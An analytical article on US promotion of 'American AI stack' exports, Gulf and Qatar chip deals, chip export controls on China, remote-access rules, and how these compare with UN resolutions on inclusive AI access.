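# American AI stack exports and the US claim to widen access to AI

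## Two accounts of how countries gain access to AI

US officials use the term "American AI stack" for the products American companies sell for running artificial intelligence (AI), treated as a single export package: chips, data centers, cloud services, models, security tools and applications. Since July 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump has promoted these exports through a Commerce Department program, which Trump created by executive order, and has presented them as the way for other countries to share in AI. Members of the United Nations (UN) had by then agreed on a different approach, in which countries should build up their own abilities with outside help and take part in governing the technology.

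UN members call wider access to AI "inclusion" or "inclusive access". US officials seldom use either term, so "recasting inclusion" is an outsider's description of US policy. Still, both accounts are aimed at the same governments, especially those of poorer countries with few chips and little AI industry.

### What UN members asked for

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, from a US draft. Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that it passed without a vote and that more than 120 other states backed it. China was among them, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). In the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), member states resolved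 to bridge the "artificial intelligence and other digital divides" between and within countries. They called for helping developing countries with infrastructure, funding, technical expertise, data and computing power. They also wanted these countries to have effective representation in the forums that govern AI.

China led a second resolution that July, and the United States co-sponsored it, as Razdan reported. This resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), goes further than the first on producing AI. Its preamble says states should have equal opportunities to design and develop AI as well as use it, and its operative part calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". That phrase is in tension with any policy of selling chips to some countries and refusing them to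 others, although the Assembly did not mention such policies. Both resolutions provide for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can refuse.

In September 2024, UN members adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, a set of commitments on digital technology that extends beyond AI. They promised to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems and to give all countries full and equal representation in AI governance. One of the Compact's principles is that fair inclusion requires tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power. Members also agreed to set up a scientific panel to assess evidence and an annual forum for discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which has regulatory power.

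None of these texts is binding. They do not require any government to transfer technology or pay for a data center, and the Compact requested only voluntary funding options. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, has described complaints that the Compact's wording grew vaguer with each revision as negotiators sought consensus. The lack of obligations is a weakness in the UN account, which sets out what countries should have but does not name a supplier.

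The Compact's four verbs cover three meanings of "inclusion". A country can be included as a user, when its people, firms and ministries use AI, whoever made it. It can be included as a builder, when it has the computing power, data and engineers to make AI or adapt it heavily. Or it can have a say in the rules, by influencing treaties, technical standards and safety requirements, and perhaps the choices of the companies that train the models. Pakistan's defence minister made a similar distinction at the Security Council in September 2025, when he asked for developing countries to have the "capacity, access, and voice" to shape AI governance. A country whose ministries use an American chatbot on an American cloud is included as a user, but may have neither the means to build AI nor a say in the rules.

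The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on how far access to using AI differs from access to building it and setting its rules. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025, and its members, drawn from all regions, serve in a personal capacity. They found that more than a billion people talk to AI systems every week, though adoption in the global South lags far behind the North. The ability to build AI is far more unevenly distributed. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15%, and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. The panel also cited a UN trade body's count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in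 the major discussions of AI governance.

The panel concluded from this that the AI divide concerns influence over the technology as well as access to it. It wrote that countries relying on foreign models, clouds and data pipelines may gain access to AI while "losing practical control over its standards ...". The panel's 75% figure illustrates this, though the panel did not say so. The figure counts machines by location, so if an American company opens a large data center in another country, the American share falls even though the company still runs the machines.

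### Exports to allies, denial to adversaries

Whether a country can buy the most advanced chips depends partly on export controls, which require a company to obtain a government licence before it sells a technology to certain foreign parties or lets them use it. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework. According to *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the rule would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips and placed the first US controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Shah, in *Reversal of certain artificial intelligence export control rules*, described little restriction for allies in the top tier, moderate restriction in the middle and significant restriction at the bottom.

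On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, objected that the rule had pushed dozens of countries down to "second-tier status", Kharon reported. US officials went on to make this complaint regularly abroad. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an audience in Delhi that the framework had "prevented AI exports" and put partners such as India in a supposed second tier. "Prevented" overstates the effect of a licensing rule that companies never had to comply with, but the rule did rank countries, and governments in the middle tier had reason to resent that.

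The repeal left the controls on China in place, and the administration soon combined exports and controls in one strategy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, states that the country must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". It also calls for turning the American lead into "an enduring global alliance, while preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation". The same pillar of the plan lists exports to "Allies and Partners" alongside an effort to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the plan also recommends an alliance with key allies to keep export-controlled technology out of adversaries' hands. Under the plan, joining the American side can mean both buying the technology and helping to deny it to others.

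Officials were open about how the United States would benefit from AI exports. In the week of the plan's release, Kratsios told a trade association that the country should share its technology and "make the entire world run on our American AI stack", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief*. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes the executive order on exports as an effort to secure American technological dominance through worldwide adoption. Such a policy can still widen access where a sale serves the American lead, but the plan gives no reason to extend access otherwise.

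### The American argument

Kratsios has made the case to foreign governments more fully than any other official. He gave an early version in South Korea to ministers from Asia-Pacific economies, published as *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025). That September he took it to the Security Council, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). His longest statement is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), a speech he gave in Delhi in February. His argument starts with the quality of American products, then moves to the difficulty of building AI alone, the slowness of adoption, the harm he attributes to global governance, and finally sovereignty. Evidence can support or undermine the earlier steps, which are factual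 claims, but the last depends on how sovereignty is defined.

"The gold standard in AI is made in America," Kratsios said in Delhi. He cited industry benchmarks and added that American chips were many times more advanced than the alternatives. The claim is sound for chips and data centers, but the American lead in models has been less steady. Digital Today reported in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that American and Chinese models were taking turns at the top of the benchmarks. By December 2026 the strongest public models were American. General rankings are also little help to a buyer who needs to know what is best at a given price, in a given language, for a clinic or a tax office.

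**No country can build the whole stack.** Kratsios called complete self-containment "unrealistic for any country", and the evidence strongly supports him. The United Nations panel found several steps in the chip supply chain where a single company has 80% or more of the world market. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips, and the American firm Nvidia designs most AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) traced most of the chips in American AI data centers to one Taiwanese manufacturer. So the United States can't build the whole stack alone either, and the "American" stack is partly Dutch and Taiwanese. Kratsios's point also doesn't by itself show that other countries should buy from Americans. The panel started from much the same fact and suggested that coalitions of countries might pool their money,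 data, energy and computing power.

**Adoption is the bottleneck.** In this view, slow uptake of existing tools holds AI back. Kratsios identified two further barriers for developing countries: the stack is expensive, and they lack people with the technical skill to deploy it. He announced new US financing programs and a corps of technical volunteers to address them. The panel largely agrees about the problem, writing that access creates no economic value by itself and that gains depend on skills, good data and changes in how organizations work. For example, AI screening for diabetic eye disease reached more than 600,000 people in India and saved the sight of thousands because a care network already existed to treat the patients it found. Kratsios's argument is strongest here, since UN resolutions do not provide the training needed to run a screening program. But much of the work in this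 example, such as treating patients, is outside what an exporter would normally include in a package.

**Global governance and a focus on risk hold poorer countries back.** At the Security Council, Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected efforts to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted from Axios (2025) because the automatic transcript garbles the phrase). In Delhi, he argued that a policy centered on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". This is the closest he comes to defining inclusion, and he describes it in terms of markets.

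Kratsios offered no case of a country that had lost access to AI because of global governance. One would be hard to find, since the UN texts are not binding and 118 countries take no part in the main discussions. His criticism fits heavy domestic regulation better, because strict rules can slow adoption. In South Korea he attacked a "European model of fear and overregulation", but Europeans made those rules for themselves, so they tell us little about the UN. There is also evidence that work on risk would serve poorer countries. The panel reported that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as an East African scam built around mobile money. At the same Security Council meeting, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global governance framework because a few countries and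 companies hold so much power over AI. The premise that global governance reduces access to AI has the least support of all the premises, and it matters because it is the reason given for rejecting the UN's route.

**Kratsios argues that buying American components gives a country "real AI sovereignty".** AI sovereignty usually means a country's control over the AI it depends on. In Delhi, Kratsios defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He advised governments to adopt the best available components now while their own companies develop alternatives. He also made a promise about the data centers that American firms would build: "They build it; it's yours."

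On this definition, a purchase is enough. Control, in the ordinary sense, depends on who can later cut off the service, change the model, read the data or refuse a licence for the next shipment of chips. Kratsios answered some of these concerns by offering encryption and domestic storage to keep sensitive data under local control, and open models that a country can retrain for its own languages. He also told the ministers in South Korea that the American fondness for "endless lawsuits" protects foreign customers, presumably because they could go to court.

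Those answers are better for some layers of the stack than for others. A government that owns its data center and runs a model whose weights it has downloaded has a fair amount of control, since the developer cannot take the model back. The United Nations panel rated outside control as medium for such models and as none for proprietary ones, which include many of the most capable American models. Later in the Delhi speech, Kratsios himself set a stricter standard when he spoke of infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control". Some American packages could meet that standard, but the argument holds only if all of them do, and switching between the two definitions makes it look as though they do.

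### What the argument leaves out

Kratsios does want each government to write AI rules for its own people. He said in Delhi that AI governance "must be local". The United States made the same point in its 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" and insisted on respect for national sovereignty. But a national law has limited reach over decisions made elsewhere. The panel observed that private firms decide much of what matters about advanced AI, including the training data, the safeguards and the timing of release. A small importing country has no part in those decisions, and under the American approach it would also have no international forum with authority over the firms.

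Washington's position on standards is harder to defend. Kratsios told the Delhi audience that the United States wanted to work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards", but the Action Plan calls for worldwide adoption of American standards. Washington may mean that it will persuade customers to adopt them rather than compel them. That distinction matters to a government with several good suppliers, but it matters much less when only one offer is affordable.

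The American position has also changed. In 2024, DW reported, the US ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, welcomed the Assembly's first resolution on AI, saying members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". Eighteen months later Kratsios told the Security Council that "ideological fixations on social equity" were among the dangers to progress. In Delhi he said obsessions with equity and climate become an excuse for bureaucracy. But in the same speech he warned that developing countries "are falling behind developed economies at a fundamental inflection point", a worry the Assembly had expressed in nearly the same terms in the China-led resolution.

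The two statements are compatible. Kratsios seems to object to equity as a principle that would entitle countries to something and require an institution to deliver it. He treats the gap as a shortage of finance and skill, which loans, volunteers and sales can reduce. A poor country might gain more from these than from an unfunded resolution, but it would be a customer, and the seller chooses its customers. Kratsios's invitation in South Korea was to "take our offered handshake and make a deal", and his offers in Delhi were to "partner nations", whereas the UN texts cover every member state. Under his argument, a country would have no claim to access if Washington regarded it as an adversary, or if it were too poor or too small to interest an American company.

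## What the United States offers: export packages and Gulf chip deals

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program and told it to invite proposals from consortia, groups of companies that bid together. Each consortium had to offer every layer of an AI system in one package. It also had to name the countries or regions it wanted to sell to, explain who would build, own and operate any data centers, and list the federal support it wanted.

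Trump's stated aims were American technological dominance, stronger relations with allies, and less dependence abroad on AI from adversaries. Wider access for poorer countries was not among them, though the program could still widen access. Trump also wanted other countries to adopt American "governance models", and his order made the Secretary of State responsible for helping partners develop regulation "conducive to the deployment of American AI systems". Governments can still write their own rules, as Kratsios wants them to, but American officials will advise them on which rules suit American sellers.

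### From the call for proposals to the menu

The Commerce Department accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The rules are in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a notice from the International Trade Administration, the department's export promotion agency. No consortium may include a company from a "country of concern", a category in US defence law that covers China. The other rules differ by layer of the AI stack.

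| Layer | What it includes | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | Normally an American company as main supplier, with at least 51% US content by value |
| 2. Data | Tools to collect, clean and label data | Any company from outside the countries of concern |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | Owners that are at least 51% American, with a looser rule for open-weight models |
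| 4. Security | Protection for models, data and infrastructure | Any company from outside the countries of concern |
| 5. Applications | Software for uses such as health care, farming or public administration | Any company from outside the countries of concern |

The hardware rule's 51% threshold for US content is a presumption, so a package can win approval without meeting it or be rejected despite meeting it. Commerce may have made it a presumption because "US content" means value from manufacturing in the United States, and most of the chips in American AI data centers come from Taiwan. A package built around those chips could struggle to reach 51%.

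For models, the looser rule applies to those whose weights anyone can download. An American company may build a package around a foreign open-weight model if it handles deployment, fine-tuning, security and support itself. Chinese open-weight models are excluded no matter who deploys them.

The program's rules give foreign companies a smaller role than the White House's presentation of it did. In February 2026, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced a National Champions Initiative, under which Commerce would include partner nations' leading AI companies in packages customized for those nations. Commerce's April rules allow a foreign "National Champion" to be the main hardware supplier or to provide the model only "in exceptional cases", and only in a package for its home country. An Indian developer could therefore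 supply a proprietary model in a package for India but not in one for Kenya. Foreign companies can use the program to sell data tools, security and applications in any market, and applications are probably the most realistic place for many countries to start building.

Training local people is central to the UN texts, but Commerce lists "workforce-training or capacity-building components" among the things applicants "may" describe, along with letters of intent from buyers and notes on the energy supply. The published criteria do not penalize a consortium for leaving training out.

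Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Commerce had hoped to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, but it named the first 33 packages on 16 November, nearly twenty weeks after the deadline. US agencies have written "SI", for Super Intelligence, instead of "AI" since an order of 29 September 2026, so the program is now called the American SI Exports Program. The new term covers ordinary AI products and does not mean AI that surpasses humans.

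The 33 packages form what Commerce calls a menu, which US officials show to foreign governments and companies. A buyer can order some layers without the rest. The sellers may get introductions to foreign officials, advocacy for particular deals, priority review of their export licence applications at Commerce, and priority referral to federal lenders. However, Commerce states in the call that designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan, any specific form of advocacy or a customer, and it reserves the right to back a rival American bid.

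Commerce scheduled a second round of applications to open on 30 November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*). Companies in this round apply for support on a single deal and need to supply only the layers it requires. This is closer to how governments usually buy technology, since few want chips, data tools, models, security and applications all at once.

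### What the buyer would own

The order and the call both require a consortium to explain who will build, own and operate the infrastructure, but neither requires a particular answer. Kratsios's promise about data centers, "They build it; it's yours," is therefore not a condition of the program, and the buyer can end up as an owner, a tenant or a subscriber.

Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the 33 packages. Stan described the package as running on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, with AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other developers. A ministry that bought it would subscribe to software that Salesforce continues to run, without owning the machines or the models.

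A subscription would be a sensible purchase for many ministries. A tax office that wants an assistant for its staff doesn't need a data center, and a poor country may lack the electricity and engineers to run one. But a subscription doesn't fit Kratsios's promise or his definition of sovereignty as "owning and using" the best technology. A data center that a consortium builds and hands over to the government would fit both much better, at least for the hardware. The government would still depend on American companies for replacement chips and probably for a proprietary model.

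Licensing can also push buyers away from ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the same week as the designations, requires sellers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts shipments to American companies that meet reporting requirements. This makes it easier for an American company to open its own data center in those countries than to sell one to a local buyer.

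### The Gulf deals

The largest chip sales have come through separate agreements between governments. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, was to build it. The Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centers and sell cloud services from them across the region, and the UAE agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, the same week. In November 2025, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

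Qatar's agreement came a year later and is larger than those two authorizations. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated 23 November. Up to 100,000 of them are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The other 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar operated by American companies.

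So "it's yours" could apply to at most a third of the chips, and even QAI's share comes with conditions. Commerce described "rigorous security requirements" like those in its earlier deals in the region, covering physical and remote access to the chips and checks on who the customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance throughout the deal. QAI would buy and house its chips, but Washington would have a continuing say over who could use them.

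The conditions are meant to stop companies that cannot legally buy the chips from renting them instead, since a chip in Doha can serve a user anywhere. Qatar may also see an advantage in having American operators, who bring customers and experience as well as oversight. The split makes Qatar mainly a host for American computing power, but all 300,000 chips would still count as outside the United States in the UN panel's figures.

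The "up to" total is the maximum Commerce will license, and each chip still needs a buyer, manufacturing capacity and a power supply. The department also did not name the chip models, which differ widely in speed, so the total alone does not show how much computing power Qatar would gain.

Commerce was open about what the United States gets, linking the deal to an economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion" that Trump had agreed with Qatar in May 2025, which includes direct investment in the United States. That figure is several times Qatar's annual output, so it must cover business spread over many years. The department also cited a $2.4 billion American trade surplus with Qatar in 2025. Few countries could offer the United States nearly as much in return.

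### Help for countries that cannot pay

For countries without gas revenue, the White House announced several kinds of help at the Delhi summit. The Treasury would launch a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI. The White House also announced new financing programs at the State Department, the Small Business Administration, the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, and the International Development Finance Corporation, which backs private investment in developing countries. A new branch of the Peace Corps, the US Tech Prosperity Corps, would send technically skilled volunteers to help public services use AI applications.

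The volunteers may be the most useful part for the poorest countries, because they address the shortage of skills without adding to a government's debts. But the White House described them as working with "import partners", which suggests countries must buy something to get the help. A health ministry that built a screening tool on a free model from elsewhere might not qualify.

The money is harder to judge because the White House gave no amounts, dates or list of eligible countries. The tools Trump listed in his order are mostly loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, which compensates an investor if, for example, a government seizes the project. These lower the cost of a deal or the risk to the seller, but borrowers still have to repay the loans. Only the technical assistance and feasibility studies resemble aid. The Small Business Administration's program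 presumably helps sellers, since the agency exists to support small American companies.

The November designations do not release any money either. They carry priority referrals, but Commerce specified in its call that each lender would keep its own underwriting standards, so priority would not make a government with a poor credit record a better credit risk. Trump's order also makes everything subject to the money that Congress provides.

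### Would the sales have happened anyway?

The most detailed criticism of the program's design appeared in June 2026, before the first deadline, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), an article on the national security law site Just Security. The article accepts the strategic case for the program. It expects China to combine the chips it can export with wider infrastructure and state backing, and wants American companies to reach contested markets first. But it argues that Commerce was on course to claim credit for deals that companies "were going to close anyway". It cites the first project marketed under the program, an AI data center in South Korea, a close ally with a strong technology industry and existing American suppliers.

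One early project is weak evidence, but the rules also favor companies that already export. The lead company in a consortium must have experience selling abroad and be able to manage delivery in several countries. Salesforce told Stan that its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries. Because consortia in the first round did not have to name a buyer, Commerce often could not ask whether federal support would change the outcome of a particular deal.

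In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce credited government advocacy since January 2025 with more than $383 billion in sales of all kinds, over five times the figure for the same period under Biden (*Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals*, 2026). The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* illustrate how the department claims credit. In August 2025, the agency announced that Commerce had secured a $50 billion deal between Boeing, GE Aerospace and Korean Air. Very few manufacturers make large jets, so Korean Air might have ordered from Boeing anyway. Officials may well have influenced the timing or size of the order, but totals of this kind count the deals that officials supported and cannot show which ones would have failed without that support.

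Commerce has a rough test of whether support matters. In the call, it told applicants that a proposal would generally have a stronger case if American engagement could "materially influence decisions" by a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Just Security proposed a firmer test, in which each company would name the obstacle blocking a deal and explain how the program would remove it. The second round makes such a test possible because every application concerns a real transaction.

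The Gulf deals are different because the chips need a licence from Commerce, so the sales could not have gone ahead without the government. But its contribution was to lift a barrier it had put up itself. Similarly, priority licence review is worth most to a company when the government's ordinary review is slow.

Official backing can also make a seller lose a deal. Just Security cites France, which put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible US government access to the data, and eventually moved to a French supplier. That project had no federal branding, and a package that American diplomats present from a government menu would be easier for opponents to attack.

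### Do wealthy buyers come first?

The Gulf states received specific numbers of chips, and the program's first advertised project was in South Korea, while the World Bank fund came without a published amount. The selection rules do not correct this imbalance. Commerce weighs compliance with the program's requirements, the goals of Trump's order, national security and cybersecurity, but not how much a buyer needs the technology. On the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page, officials offer to arrange deals for "trusted foreign buyers" but do not define "trusted".

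Supporters of the policy would reply that this is what an export program is for. William Kimmitt, who oversees international trade at Commerce, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI depends on exporting "to allies around the world". When Commerce opened the call, he also cited high-value American jobs as a benefit, the International Trade Administration reported. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Fedasiuk (2026) argued for exporting advanced computing power, though not to China. By these standards, a sale to Qatar is a success even if other countries go without. Rich buyers also need no subsidy, and data centers in the Gulf could eventually serve poorer countries nearby, if customers there can afford the service.

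This is a reasonable defence of an industrial policy, but it gives up much of what Kratsios offered developing countries in Delhi. The Just Security article proposes redirecting the program toward large "swing states" that might otherwise choose Chinese systems, but acknowledges that the deals that most need government support are also the most likely to become expensive failures. This change would probably help a country like Indonesia, but it would do little for Sierra Leone, which is too small to be much of a market and unlikely to be a strategic priority.

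## What the United States withholds: chips, remote computing and models

The Commerce Department promotes the American AI stack abroad and decides which parts to withhold from foreigners. It has controlled exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and since November 2023 it has applied the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2025) described further restrictions from the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first days of Trump's second term. Since then, Commerce has loosened the limits on chips for China and tightened those on data centers elsewhere. For 18 days in June 2026, it also barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from two American models.

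### Chips for China

The main dispute in 2025 was over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China with computing power reduced to stay below the limits then in force. In April the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence anyway, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July officials promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal on CNBC by arguing that Chinese developers should become hooked on American technology, an argument much like the one officials make for selling to allies.

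The next decision concerned the H200, a considerably stronger chip that companies use to train and run advanced models. After a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in late 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms and took effect on 15 January. The Bureau had previously reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", so it normally refused them. It now decides case by case for the H200, equivalents such as AMD's MI325X, and weaker chips.

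The seller must certify that exports will not delay any American customer's order. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. Since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they pass through the United States on their way to China and incur a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

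The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the national security benefits of American leadership in AI as its reason for allowing H200 sales to China, and said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities below America's. It didn't explain how the sales would protect that lead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues the opposite, that the sales give China high-end chips it would otherwise lack and help it develop better frontier models.

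Few chips arrived at first. The head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

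Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and planned no more shipments, AsiaOne reported. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval. For much of 2026, then, China's import limits kept out more H200s than American controls did.

Nvidia's current generation of chips, Blackwell, is still off limits. Trump said in Shenzhen that same week that he would allow Blackwell sales in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). "Keeping controls on China" is still an accurate but loose description of the policy. Washington now tries to keep China about a generation behind instead of denying it all advanced chips, and the limit rises as Nvidia's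 products improve.

The administration has loosened some controls and kept others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended until 9 November 2026 a rule that had extended restrictions to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. But the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company applying for H200s in Shanghai could therefore have some hope of success, while its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur could normally expect a refusal. Congress may narrow the president's discretion through the AI Overwatch Act, which would let it block chip sales to China. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026) reported in November that the bill had entered negotiations over the annual defense package.

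### Renting chips in other countries

A company that cannot buy a chip may still rent time on one. Mondaq noted that for nearly twenty years US rules had not counted cloud computing as an export. Crowell & Moring (2026) reported that on 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy advanced chips. But a Malaysian company could lawfully buy the same chips and rent them to one of those subsidiaries. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access and so close what Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* calls the perceived "cloud loophole".

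The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 restricts the rental of advanced chips by controlling their shipment. Anyone who ships these chips to a data center, in any country, now needs a licence if they know that it will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese company could presumably still rent chips abroad to rank videos or suggest products.

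"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. A Chinese customer can rent less than this without triggering the requirement, but cannot avoid it by splitting work across connected sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers count together if they share resources and work as a unified whole.

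The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if a data center has no Chinese customers, because the Bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted. One case behind the concern is Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer. US authorities have been investigating it since 2024 as part of a broader inquiry into diversion to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing under US export controls.

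The rule's effect on lawful business depends on where the data center is. A Kenyan operator that rents computing power to local banks and hospitals needs no new licence, although its supplier will probably ask who owns its customers, because the Bureau expects checks on indirect ownership. If the operator later takes on a large Chinese customer, it will need a licence itself, even though it already owns the chips. The same business in Jakarta needs a licence before its first chips arrive. To avoid the paperwork, some operators will probably turn away all Chinese customers, including those the Bureau might have approved.

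Data centers that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster believes some of the Bureau's statements about the legal status of these arrangements could be challenged. The public can comment until 19 January, but the rule is already in force.

The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This makes it harder for foreign buyers to know whose view of a sale will prevail in Washington.

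The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Framework, including its category for controlling model weights. But five months earlier, Commerce had restricted two models without relying on the framework.

### The June 2026 directive

In early June 2026 Trump signed an order on voluntary testing of advanced models before release. The order did not create a licensing system. Days later Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release.

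On Friday 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that both models now required a licence for any location outside the United States and for any foreign person inside it. Axios' *Scoop* reported that officials feared the models' safeguards were not secure enough. Anthropic called the action a "misunderstanding", and DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that the company considered the weaknesses minor and also present in rival systems.

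Late that night Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Separating users by nationality would have been very difficult. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that the controls could apply whenever a customer's foreign employee used a model or company software automatically sent it a request. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Britain asked for an exception the following week, and the administration refused.

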